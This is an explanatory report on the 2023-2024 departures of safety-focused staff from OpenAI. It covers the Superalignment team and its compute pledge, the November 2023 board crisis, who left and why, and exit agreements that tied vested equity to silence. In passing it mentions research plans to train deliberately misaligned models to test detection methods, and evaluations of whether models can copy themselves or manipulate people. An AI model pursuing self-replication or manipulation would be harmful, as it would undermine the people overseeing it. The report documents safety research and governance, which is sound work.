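# The departures of safety-concerned staff from OpenAI in 2023–2024 and their effect on those who stayed

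## What was OpenAI's safety staff before the departures?

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. In 2024 it lost both leaders of the team it had set up to control AI more capable than people, and it dissolved the team. Perhaps half of its staff working on long-term AI risk left that year. Whether their leaving did any good depends partly on whether the colleagues who stayed thought or acted differently once many of the most worried staff had gone.

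OpenAI's stated goal is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which its charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In the charter, OpenAI also accepts a primary duty to humanity and, unusually for a company, promises to stop competing with another careful project and start helping it if that project comes close to AGI first.

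Alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. The usual technique in 2023 was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training shifts the model towards the ones they prefer. This works only as far as people can judge the answers. A system much more capable than its raters could produce plans or code they have no way to check, so the developer could learn very little from their approval.

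Catastrophe risk is the chance that advanced AI causes mass death or a permanent loss of human control. Concern about this risk was OpenAI's official position as well as a private worry among staff. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which announced a new research team, warned that AI far beyond human ability could disempower humanity or even end it, and might arrive within the decade. The safety-concerned staff were the employees whose work or stated motive was reducing this risk. Colleagues who kept ChatGPT from giving abusive or misleading answers also did safety work, but of a more everyday kind.

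### A nonprofit in charge of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In March 2019, it announced a new "capped-profit" company to raise the billions of dollars it needed to build large models (OpenAI, 2019). The company would employ most of the staff. Investors and employees could profit up to a limit agreed in advance, which for the first investors was 100 times their investment. Anything above the limit would go to the nonprofit.

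The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at any one time, and only directors without a stake could vote where the interests of investors and staff might conflict with the mission. Investors and employees all signed agreements that the charter came first, even at the cost of some or all of their money. On paper, a handful of people who owned none of the company could dismiss its chief executive for the sake of the mission. (In 2025 OpenAI turned the business into a public benefit corporation, still under the nonprofit's control.)

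Employees had a large financial stake in OpenAI's for-profit. OpenAI said it created the new structure partly to attract staff with "startup-like equity," and much of a researcher's pay came in that form. By late 2023 the for-profit was reportedly worth $80 billion to $90 billion, according to *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, a post on a Columbia Law School blog.

The workforce had changed as well. In early 2019 the company had about 100 employees in three areas (capabilities, safety and policy), and it said publicly that it was focusing on new technology rather than commercial products. By November 2023 it had about 770 employees and one of the best-known consumer products in the world, so at least 670 of its employees had joined after it turned to outside investors. The people who worried most about catastrophe were already a small minority in a fast-growing business.

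### The groups that worked on long-term risk

Some safety-minded people had already left OpenAI. Seven former leaders of the company left in 2020 and 2021 and founded a rival, Anthropic, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026).

Superalignment, which OpenAI announced on 5 July 2023, was the most prominent of the remaining groups. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder and board member, led it with Jan Leike, who had run the earlier alignment team. Leike wrote at the time that most of that team had joined the new group, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, put the group at about 25 people when OpenAI closed it in May 2024, or about 3% of the company's headcount the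 previous November.

The team planned to have AI do most of the work on alignment. It would build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then run it on vast amounts of computing power to work out how to align stronger systems. To train the first one, people would use AI systems to help them evaluate other AI systems, and would study how models generalise from supervised tasks to tasks that nobody can supervise. They would then search the resulting model automatically for bad behaviour and for warning signs in its internal workings. Finally, they would deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether their methods detected them. In December 2023, the team published an early part of this work, experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one.

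Preparedness, the second group, dealt with nearer dangers. OpenAI launched it in October 2023 under Aleksander Madry to test whether new models could help someone mount a cyberattack, build a biological or nuclear weapon, or manipulate individuals, and whether a model could copy itself and adapt without human help. The group barely existed during the November crisis. In a talk that December, *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, Madry (2023) still called it a team he was building. OpenAI (2023) did not publish a first version of the rules the group was to apply until 18 December. Under those rules, a model's measured risk could limit its release or further development.

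OpenAI also had governance researchers, who worked on policy questions such as how to test for dangerous abilities and how to govern AI agents that act on their own. Their senior figure was Miles Brundage, who had joined in 2018. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he described his job as advising OpenAI's executives and board on readiness for AGI. By 2024 this work had its own team, AGI Readiness, which Fortune (2024) described as thinking about policies to prepare both the company and society at large. The team's influence came through advice, and neither Brundage's account nor Fortune's describes it as having the power to stop a release.

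To the extent that anyone below the nonprofit's board had that power, it was the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft, its largest investor. This body had to approve the release of any model above a certain capability level, as OpenAI (2023) explained before a summit on AI safety in Britain. It did not decide which models to train.

### What the company promised Superalignment

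In its July announcement, OpenAI gave the team the goal of solving "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years", or by mid-2027. OpenAI admitted that the effort might fail. To succeed, the team would need both a solution and evidence that convinced the machine learning and safety community that it worked.

OpenAI backed the announcement with resources, writing that it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Compute is the processing power of the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Without it, a safety team can do little with large models beyond writing papers about them.

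The pledge covered a fifth of the compute OpenAI had "secured to date" in mid-2023, so the team's share of the total would shrink as the company bought more chips. If OpenAI's compute grew fivefold, that fifth would become 4%. The schedule was also unclear. A person familiar with the team told Kahn that the company never set a clear way of calculating the figure, and that the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or perhaps 1% or 2% for three years with the bulk in the fourth. The first option would have given the team four times as much compute in total as the second. Under the third, nobody could have shown a breach before 2027.

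It was also unclear who would get the chips. OpenAI pledged them to "the problem" and said it expected many teams to contribute, so it could count other teams' work toward the pledge. When it restated the promise that October, it said it "planned" to dedicate 20% of the compute secured by June 2023 to "this effort", which clarified little beyond the cut-off date. Whether the team received the compute it had been led to expect became one of the main grievances of 2024.

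### The crisis of November 2023

Much of what the public knows about the next episode comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in which the main people involved testified under oath in 2025 and 2026. Musk co-founded OpenAI, left its board in 2018, and now owns a competitor.

Sutskever testified in an October 2025 deposition that he had been considering removing Altman for at least a year. He had not thought it feasible until several departures from the board left a majority that was not obviously friendly with Altman. He took his concerns to the three independent directors: Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. They asked for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo in a disappearing email because he feared it would leak. The memo began by accusing Altman of consistently lying, undermining his executives and setting them against one another.

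The testimony only partly supports reading all this as a fight about safety. Toner told the court that there was no single cause, and described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to board oversight. Sutskever linked Altman's conduct to safety in general terms, testifying that it was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). The most concrete evidence came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, who said under oath that Altman had falsely told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board (Harrison Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury*, 2026).

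Sutskever's memo appears to describe the same incident, but he admitted that he had heard about it from Murati and had not checked it with anyone else involved. He also called the board's process rushed. Altman told the court that he was an honest and trustworthy businessperson. Sutskever had no obvious financial motive to damage OpenAI, since Reuters put his remaining stake in the company at about $7 billion.

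On Friday 17 November 2023, the board announced that it had fired Altman, saying he "was not consistently candid" with it. Fortune (2023) reported that Murati would stand in as chief executive. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and an ally of Altman, lost his board seat the same day. Sutskever later said he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

In the days after the board fired Altman, the executives told it that OpenAI would be destroyed unless he returned, and that letting this happen could not be consistent with the company's mission. Sutskever, who disagreed with Toner, recalled her answering that it could be. The directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over the combined company, but the discussions soon ended. Murati, the interim chief executive, began working to bring Altman back, and the board replaced her with Emmett Shear,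 the former head of the streaming site Twitch.

By Monday, staff were circulating a letter to the board. City AM's *OpenAI employees threaten mass exodus unless board resigns* printed the text, in which the signatories called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and wrote that they might leave for Microsoft unless the whole board resigned and Altman returned. They also wanted Brockman back and named two new directors they would accept, Mobile World Live reported. City AM counted some 500 signatures; by the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Sutskever, who had signed, said publicly that he "deeply regrets" his part in the firing, as Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported that morning in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*. In 2026 he testified that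 he had signed to keep the company from being destroyed.

Altman returned five days after his dismissal, with investors led by Microsoft also pressing for his return (Fortune, 2023). Of the four directors who had removed him, Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board and only D'Angelo stayed. In June 2026, Murati still maintained that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if Altman had not returned, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report of her remarks at a Bloomberg conference.

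Six months before the best-known safety resignations, 97% of OpenAI's employees signed a threat to quit in support of its management. This is the closest thing to a census of staff opinion before the departures, but it is weak evidence that those who signed thought OpenAI was handling catastrophic risk well. They could have signed because they admired Altman, wanted to protect their equity, or thought the board had bungled a decision that might have been right. The threat also carried little risk, since Microsoft had offered everyone jobs. Only 23 people in the whole company had not signed, fewer than the Superalignment team had as members the following spring, so the safety-concerned staff cannot have stood apart as a bloc.

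The directors most associated with safety had used the one formal power that the 2019 structure gave them over the chief executive, the power to fire him, and had lost their seats as a result. Anyone at OpenAI who still had doubts about Altman could see that the attempt to remove him had failed. The Superalignment team also lost its protector, Sutskever, who never came back to work after Altman's return. People who knew the team told Kahn that no one else on it had the standing to win arguments over computing power.

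## Who left, when, and what reasons did they give?

The departures began within three months of Altman's return. William Saunders, a researcher on the Superalignment team, resigned on 15 February 2024 and declined to say why. By the end of the year, at least 21 more people who worked on long-term risk or led safety research had left. The table gives the date each person announced the move, if they did, and their last day at work if it was different. A dash means that news reports of the departure mention no reason or no new job.

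| Date | Who | Quit or fired | Reason given on leaving | Next job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 February 2024 | William Saunders, Superalignment researcher | Quit | Declined to comment | – |
| April 2024 | Daniel Kokotajlo, governance researcher | Quit | Lost trust in OpenAI's leaders to handle AGI responsibly | – |
| By mid-May 2024 | Cullen O'Keefe, governance researcher | Quit | – | Research director, Institute for Law & AI |
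| By mid-May 2024 | Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, Superalignment researchers | Fired | Alleged leaks (OpenAI's reason) | – |
| By mid-May 2024 | Ryan Lowe, researcher | Left | – | – |
| 14 May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever, chief scientist and Superalignment co-lead | Quit | A personal project | His own AI start-up |
| 14 May 2024 (last day 16 May) | Jan Leike, head of alignment and Superalignment co-lead | Quit | Disagreed with leaders over the company's priorities | Anthropic |
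| Mid-May to late August 2024 | Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu, Jonathan Uesato, Steven Bills and Yuri Burda, researchers | Quit | – | – |
| Mid-May to late August 2024 | Todor Markov, researcher | Quit | – | Anthropic |
| August 2024 | John Schulman, co-founder and alignment lead | Quit | To concentrate on safe AI | Anthropic |
| Mid-May to mid-November 2024 | Carroll Wainwright, researcher | Left | – | – |
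| 23 October 2024 (last day 25 October) | Miles Brundage, senior adviser for AGI readiness | Quit | Freedom to publish, independence | Nonprofit policy work |
| 8 November 2024 (last day 15 November) | Lilian Weng, vice president of research and safety | Quit | – | Thinking Machines Lab |
| 13 November 2024 | Richard Ngo, governance researcher | Quit | Harder to trust that the work would do good, among other reasons | Mostly independent research |
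| Mid-November 2024 (announced 27 January 2025) | Steven Adler, safety lead | Quit | Fear of the pace of AI and the race to AGI | – |
| Late November 2024 | Rosie Campbell, head of the Policy Frontiers team | Quit | Brundage's exit and the end of the AGI Readiness team | A break |

### The first to leave

The early departures included both technical and policy staff. Kokotajlo and O'Keefe belonged to the AI governance team, according to Lawfare, a website on law and national security. OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner and Izmailov over alleged leaks, The Decoder reported, citing Vox. Aschenbrenner, who had earlier written a memo criticising the company's security, disputed the allegation.

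Kokotajlo gave the fullest explanation of anyone who left that spring. He had joined in 2022 hoping that OpenAI would behave more responsibly as it got closer to AGI, but it "slowly became clear to many of us that this would not happen", he said in a statement to Vox that The Decoder reprinted. He refused to sign the company's exit agreement, which left him freer than most to criticise it, although the confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining still bound him.

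Kokotajlo explained his departure in an August 2024 interview for *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024). He thought OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for what would follow. He had doubts before the November crisis, but the removal of three safety-focused directors "sealed the deal". He described a "chilling effect" on colleagues who wanted to publish research on the risks of AGI, and said the communications and lobbying staff were gaining influence over what could be published. His only regret was not leaving sooner.

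He also felt that OpenAI had abandoned a plan. As he understood it in 2022, AI companies would test their models for dangerous abilities and promise to act if a model crossed certain thresholds, and those promises would then become a template for law. OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047, a California bill on the most powerful models, looked to him like a betrayal of that plan. The dispute over the bill peaked months after he quit, so it probably confirmed his decision more than it caused it.

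### May 2024, day by day

On 13 May 2024, OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that could hold a spoken conversation in real time. Sources cited by Meyer (2024) in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* said staff had just nine days to test its safety before the launch.

On Tuesday, Sutskever announced that he was leaving after almost ten years. He said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial", and praised Altman, Brockman, Murati and his successor as chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Leike followed within hours, writing only "I resigned." *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues* (Hetzner, 2024) collected colleagues' reactions the next morning. Wainwright wrote that nobody had pushed harder than Leike to make AGI safe and that the company would be worse off without him. Wainwright had also left by November.

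Leike's last day was Thursday, and on Friday he explained why he had left in a thread on X. He wrote that he had joined because he thought OpenAI would be the best place in the world for research on controlling AI smarter than people. He had disagreed with its leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time", and they had reached a breaking point. He wanted OpenAI to put much more of its effort into preparing for the next generations of models, including work on security, monitoring, alignment and effects on society. Some of this was everyday safety work, so his complaint went beyond the treatment of his own team.

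Newspapers quoted Jan Leike's statement that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He also wrote that his team had spent months "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get compute. He did not name Altman or any product.

The same day, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved the Superalignment team and would fold it into its wider research, according to *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). Kahn wrote that after Leike resigned, the company told the remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them, but OpenAI said that the integration had begun "weeks ago", according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024).

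Both accounts could be true if OpenAI began moving the team's work elsewhere before formally closing the team. The timing matters because if OpenAI was already breaking up the team in April, the reorganisation may have helped drive its leaders out. Otherwise, the company closed a team it had called vital within days of losing the team's leaders, when it could have appointed new ones.

Axios pointed out that Google and Meta, like OpenAI, had dispersed the members of safety teams, and that all the companies argued safety work belonged throughout the business rather than in a separate team. Critics replied that only a dedicated team could be sure of resources and a say in decisions. Superalignment had been a dedicated team with a public promise of resources, but its members said this had not been enough.

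Altman replied briefly to Leike on Friday, agreeing that "we have a lot more to do". A longer reply signed by Altman and Brockman followed on Saturday morning. They said OpenAI had raised awareness of AGI's risks and promise, had worked hard to release GPT-4 safely, and had adopted its Preparedness Framework to keep up with stronger models. They accepted that safety might delay future releases, but did not mention the compute pledge. They also said there was "no proven playbook" for reaching AGI, so the company would learn from close testing of real systems. Kahn read this as a shift away from theoretical work on controlling future models, which had been the purpose of Superalignment.

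### The dispute over compute

When the team started in July 2023, Leike was pleased with the promise of a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. He wrote that 20% "is not a small amount", AIwire reported. Ten months later, about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that the team had never received close to that much.

According to the sources, OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and the Superalignment team's share was far below 20%. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for "flex" compute, extra chips for new projects. The team asked repeatedly, and the leadership routinely said no. The sources said Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, usually delivered the refusals, and that others, including Murati, took part in the decisions. The team still published some work, but one source said the lack of chips blocked its more ambitious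 ideas.

The sources disagreed about when the trouble started. Five backed Leike's account and said access got worse after the November crisis, when Sutskever stopped defending the team's budget. One said the problems had existed from the beginning. If that person was right, OpenAI was already neglecting the pledge while Sutskever, its chief scientist, was co-leading the team, so the failed attempt to remove Altman cannot be the main explanation.

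OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's questions, but the case against the company has gaps. Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared for their jobs, their vested equity or both. The report contains no figures for what the team asked for or received, or for how often other research groups were refused in the same way. Every large AI developer is short of chips, and a team that loses budget arguments will tend to think the process is unfair.

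Even so, the central claim is probably right. About six people gave consistent accounts, and Leike made a milder version of the same complaint under his own name. The pledge was worded loosely enough to give OpenAI time to catch up, but the company closed the team after ten months and so lost the people best placed to notice whether it did.

### The end of AGI Readiness

The second wave of departures came from the policy side. On Wednesday 23 October, Brundage announced that he would leave that Friday after more than six years. He gave three reasons in his post and said he could not easily rank them.

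He wanted to publish more freely. OpenAI had become so prominent, and so many people reviewed its output, that he could not write about every topic he thought important. He found the rules too restrictive for him, though he did not call them unreasonable and had helped write several versions of them. He also wanted more independence, because he found it hard to be impartial about a company while working there, and outsiders had reason to discount policy ideas from the industry. Finally, he felt he had largely finished his work, having already told the executives and the board what he thought OpenAI needed to do and where the gaps were.

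In the most quoted sentence of his post, Brundage wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that the world isn't ready either. He added that OpenAI's leaders would not find this controversial, and that being unready now was different from being off course. He welcomed recent additions to the board and said he was excited to see the company invest more in safety. Altman had commented on a draft of the post. OpenAI offered Brundage money, compute credits and early access to models for his next project. He had not decided whether to accept, because doing so might compromise his independence or appear to.

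Meyer suggested another motive. OpenAI had hired senior policy staff above and around Brundage, and his job had narrowed from safety testing and current policy to AGI alone. Losing his economics researchers to a new chief economist may have finally prompted him to leave. This is a guess, since Brundage's post does not mention it and he did not immediately respond to Meyer's request for comment.

OpenAI broke up the AGI Readiness team when Brundage left. He said that its economists were moving to the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, that everyone else was being distributed among other teams, and that he was handing some projects to Mission Alignment, a group that Josh Achiam was building. He did not explain whether OpenAI ended the team because he was leaving or had planned to do so anyway. OpenAI later disbanded Mission Alignment too and moved its seven employees elsewhere, according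 to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

Four more people from the table left within about five weeks of Brundage. Weng, who led safety research across the company, announced her resignation on 8 November without disclosing her plans, according to News Minimalist's *OpenAI safety researcher Lilian Weng announces departure after seven years*. Ngo, who reported to Brundage, followed on 13 November. Adler left in mid-November, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Researcher Resigns Citing Fear Of AI's Rapid Development*, but said nothing publicly until January. Campbell, who had worked closely with Brundage for years, left at the end of November.

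Brundage's departure plainly helped to cause Campbell's. She told colleagues that after his exit and the dissolution of AGI Readiness, she could pursue safe AGI more effectively elsewhere, and that she could no longer see a place for her kind of work at OpenAI. PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity* highlighted the same two events. Campbell also mentioned "the loss of so many people who shaped our culture". Ngo's message offers less evidence that one departure led to another. He noted that he was following Brundage, but also wrote that "there was no single main driver of my decision", Data Center Dynamics reported.

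### Which exits were protests?

When they left, only Kokotajlo and Leike gave OpenAI's leaders and priorities as their main reason. Ngo and Campbell came close to doing the same. Ngo had "a lot of unanswered questions" about the past year, which made it harder for him to trust that his work would benefit the world, according to Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI*. He also wrote that he had really enjoyed his time there. In a later online discussion, he said that untrustworthy leadership had been a significant factor in his leaving, but bad safety policies had not.

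Adler was alarmed about the whole industry. *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he called the race to AGI "a very risky gamble, with huge downside" and said no lab had a solution to alignment. He thought even a developer that wanted to be careful would have to speed up, because its rivals could cut corners. That is a reason to want regulation, but it does not imply that OpenAI was worse than its competitors.

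Schulman left to focus on AI safety and did not blame OpenAI. O'Keefe took a research post. Some other well-known departures in 2024 had little to do with catastrophic risk. Murati, McGrew and another research executive all announced on 25 September that they were leaving. Suchir Balaji, a researcher who left in August, objected mainly to OpenAI's use of copyrighted data.

Sutskever's reasons for leaving are the hardest to determine. His farewell message expressed full confidence in Altman's leadership, but he had tried to remove Altman six months earlier, and he went on to found a start-up devoted to safe AI. He may have changed his mind about Altman, or he may only have been polite. A friendly goodbye is weak evidence that the person leaving was content, particularly at a company whose exit agreements discouraged criticism.

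In April 2025, twelve former employees filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit to oppose OpenAI's plan to free its business from the nonprofit's control. NBC San Diego listed all twelve, eight of whom are in the table: Adler, Campbell, Kokotajlo, Markov, Ngo, Saunders, Wainwright and Wu. Saunders had refused to comment when he resigned, and Goldman had recorded no reason for Markov or Wu. Markov added his own declaration, calling Altman "a person of low integrity", according to Fortune (2025). By then he worked for Anthropic, a competitor, and the brief was about corporate structure, not safety research. The filings still show that some people who had left quietly had serious objections, but not that those objections were why they left.

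In their last messages, several of the leavers addressed the colleagues who were staying, and none urged them to quit. Leike told employees that he was counting on them to change the culture and asked them to act with "the gravitas appropriate for what you're building". Campbell asked for much the same and urged her colleagues to say true things even when they were inconvenient. Ngo hoped they would be clear about when a decision really served the mission. Brundage went furthest, writing that in many or most cases people should work at OpenAI, since each person's actions and statements helped to form its culture.

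### How many went?

The claim that OpenAI lost about half of its long-term safety staff comes from Kokotajlo. In August 2024 he told Goldman that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 were left, after departures over roughly the first eight months of the year. He said the departures weren't coordinated and that people were "individually giving up". Nine months earlier, almost all of the company's employees had threatened to leave together, and they got what they demanded within days.

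Kokotajlo had left OpenAI four months before he gave these numbers. He still had friends on the safety staff, so he was well placed to know, but he was also a committed critic of the company. He did not publish a list, and Goldman's article does not say exactly which jobs he counted. In response, OpenAI defended its safety record and welcomed "rigorous debate", but did not give its own count.

The number of people who left, at least, is easy to check. Goldman named eight researchers who had left since the May resignations. Sutskever, Leike, Kokotajlo, Saunders, O'Keefe, Lowe and the two researchers OpenAI fired bring the total to 16, slightly more than Kokotajlo's figure implies. He may have left out Sutskever, who had not worked since November, or the two researchers who were fired.

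The starting figure of 30 is less certain. Kahn reported that Superalignment had about 25 members when it closed, and at least five had already left. That makes about 30 on one team, before adding the governance researchers or anyone else who studied long-term risk. If the true total was 40, the 16 known departures would be 40% of it. News Minimalist reported that Weng's safety systems team had more than 80 members that autumn, and counting all of them alongside Kokotajlo's 30 would lower the share who left to about 15%. Among people whose main concern was catastrophe, a loss of between a third and a half seems a fair estimate.

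Some of them would have left anyway through ordinary turnover. Brundage called his six years "pretty long by OpenAI standards", though that partly reflects how many people the company had recently hired. As a rough comparison, only three of the eleven founders remained by September 2024, according to Fortune (2024), a loss of about 14% a year since 2015. Kokotajlo's figures imply a rate of about 60% a year. Founders are unusual employees, and OpenAI's other researchers over the same eight months would be a better comparison, but the gap is so large that ordinary turnover is unlikely to explain it.

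These 14 people were less than 2% of the 770 who worked at OpenAI in November 2023, so most employees could have gone through 2024 without losing anyone from their own team to a dispute over catastrophe risk. The departures affected the safety staff much more, and more of them left after Kokotajlo's count. If Brundage, Ngo, Adler and Campbell were all among the 16 he counted as remaining, only about 12 of the original 30 were still at OpenAI at the end of the year.

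## How did the exit agreements tie equity to silence?

Most of the people who left OpenAI before mid-May 2024 gave the public little or no explanation, partly because of a contract that outsiders first learned about on 17 May, the day Leike posted his criticism. Piper (2024) reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, an article for the news site Vox, that departing staff had to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. Vox published many of the documents five days later.

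### How the terms worked

Vested equity is a stake in the company that an employee has already earned under the contract. OpenAI granted equity as "profit participation units", which gave the holder a claim on future profits. Business Insider reported a typical package of $300,000 a year in salary and about $500,000 a year in units. The units were not traded on a stock exchange, so staff could turn them into cash only when OpenAI arranged a tender offer, an occasional chance for current and former employees to sell to investors.

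Employees accepted the first condition when they joined. Under the equity terms, anyone who left had to sign a "general release" within 60 days or forfeit their units, including vested ones. A general release is normally a promise not to sue over past disputes, so even a careful new hire had little reason to worry about it.

Employees saw the remaining terms only when they left. In a separation letter, OpenAI told holders of vested units that "you are required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep them. The release contained a lifetime non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company. Signers also had to keep the agreement secret, and even acknowledging that it existed would break it. In return, OpenAI offered only the equity they had already earned. Employees who refused to sign, or who signed and later criticised the company, could lose that equity.

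Departing employees often had much less than 60 days to sign. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the paperwork expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week to study it, a company representative replied that the agreement "requires your signature within 7 days". Another representative warned a second employee that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity" and said the company was following the rules. Most people gave in to the pressure and signed.

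When one departing employee refused to sign the first version and hired a lawyer, OpenAI changed its threat. It stopped saying that he could lose his units and wrote instead that, without a signature, "you will not be eligible to participate in future tender events". He would still own the units but have no way to sell them, perhaps for many years. OpenAI could make this threat and still truthfully say that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

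The founding documents of the holding company that managed the equity let OpenAI decide who could take part in tender offers and reduce the vested units of anyone it fired to zero, "at the sole and absolute discretion of the company". *OpenAI #8*, by the blogger Zvi, collected further findings by CNBC. In at least two tender offers, former employees could sell no more than $2 million of equity, while current employees could sell $10 million. OpenAI could also buy out former employees at "fair market value" at any time. This alarmed some former employees because they had told the tax authorities that their units were worth $0 when granted. OpenAI said it had never required anyone to sell at that price.

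### What Kokotajlo turned down

Kokotajlo understood from the exit paperwork and his exchanges with OpenAI that he would lose his vested equity in 60 days if he did not sign. In a statement that Zvi reprinted, he said that he and his wife decided his freedom to speak mattered more. He told OpenAI that he thought the policy was unethical, and the company accepted his decision.

TIME put Kokotajlo's equity at about $2 million. Replying to a forum post by simeon_c, who wanted to raise money for him, Kokotajlo guessed that the equity was at least 85% of his family's net worth. He later confirmed to another reader that the family had about $15 left for every $85 he gave up. If TIME's figure is right, that left them with roughly $350,000. Both the $2 million and the 85% are rough estimates, and Kokotajlo said it was unclear how to value the equity units.

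He refused only the new promises, and his original confidentiality terms still applied. This preserved his right to give his opinion of OpenAI and to criticise it using information that was already public. He wrote that he did not yet know what he wanted to say and was unsure whether the sacrifice was worth it.

In the end he kept the equity too. Zvi reported that Lawrence Lessig, a lawyer who represented him and ten other OpenAI employees for free, wrote in June that the company had restored it. If the 60 days ran from an April departure, they had not expired when OpenAI changed its policy on 23 May, so the company may never have formally cancelled his units. But he expected to lose them when he made his decision.

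OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner that spring. He said this happened just before his first equity was due to vest, and that the company then offered him close to $1 million of it if he signed the exit documents. He refused. Because he had not yet earned that equity, the offer was more like severance paid in exchange for a promise.

### A price that colleagues could not see

The longer people worked at OpenAI, the more they stood to lose by criticising it after they left. By Business Insider's figures, each year of vesting put roughly another $500,000 at risk, not counting any rise in the company's value. The former employee would bear the whole loss, while most of the benefit of a useful warning would go to other people.

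Current employees could not easily find out about these terms. They had agreed to sign a release without seeing one, and former colleagues who had signed could not mention it. Someone who planned to stay for a few years, leave and then speak out might learn only in their last week that speaking out could risk their equity.

The secrecy also made departures harder to interpret. Colleagues who weren't close friends had no good way to tell whether someone who left quietly had signed away the right to complain. If they assumed that the person had no serious objection, they may have judged OpenAI too favourably.

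The reaction in May suggests that many staff had not known the terms. Vox's sources inside the company described a "firestorm". According to a CNBC report that Zvi quoted, an employee who resigned soon afterwards wrote on OpenAI's internal Slack that the news had left them "shocked and angered" and that the leadership's responses had "completely broken" their trust. This evidence comes from one message and a few anonymous sources, but it would be odd for people to be so angry about terms they already understood.

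Money was probably only part of what kept former employees quiet. Beth Barnes, who signed the release and went on to work at METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, could not recall fear of financial penalties ever affecting her decisions. However, she had sold all her OpenAI equity in 2023, so by 2024 she had less to lose than most. She thought the larger obstacles were ordinary confidentiality agreements, the informal ways an AI company can make life harder for critics and their friends, and researchers' wish to be seen as neutral experts. OpenAI could drop the non-disparagement clause without removing any of these obstacles.

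### The week after the story broke

OpenAI did not answer Piper's questions before her article appeared. Afterwards, a spokesperson told her that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Sources close to OpenAI told her this was a change from the policy as they had understood it. When she asked the spokesperson whether the policy had changed, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

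Altman apologised on X on Saturday 18 May. He confirmed that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, but said the company had never used it. He called this one of the few times he had been truly embarrassed running OpenAI, and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." He said staff had been correcting the paperwork for about a month, and invited former employees who had signed it to contact him. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told employees in an internal message that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier, and he took the blame for the delay.

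On 22 May, Vox published documents with the executives' signatures. Kwon and Diane Yoon, the vice president in charge of personnel, had signed the separation letter that contained the 60-day demand. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the release. Altman had signed the holding company's documents, dated 10 April 2023, in three places.

These signatures do not prove that Altman lied. Chief executives sign many long documents drafted by lawyers, and he may not have read the relevant clauses. It is harder to believe that nobody senior understood the policy. The letter Kwon signed was clear, and OpenAI's representatives were telling departing employees that spring that the same rule applied to everyone. Vox asked how the clauses had got into the holding company's documents without Altman's knowledge, and OpenAI did not answer directly. Even if Altman did not know, the company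 had spent five years threatening to take its employees' most valuable asset.

OpenAI went further than Altman's apology on Thursday 23 May, when it wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed. It promised to remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard paperwork and to release past signers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered "a majority" of past employees. The exception was mutual clauses, in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the leaver. Piper later wrote that Sutskever had a mutual clause and that Anthropic's leaders probably did too.

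### What the release left open

| Term | OpenAI's position after 23 May 2024 |
|---|---|
| Leavers lose vested units unless they sign within 60 days | Promised not to cancel vested units |
| Lifelong ban on criticism | Dropped for new leavers; past signers free unless the clause was mutual |
| Ban on disclosing the agreement | Unclear in some of the emails |
| Company chooses who may sell in tender offers | Said it did not expect former employees' access to change |
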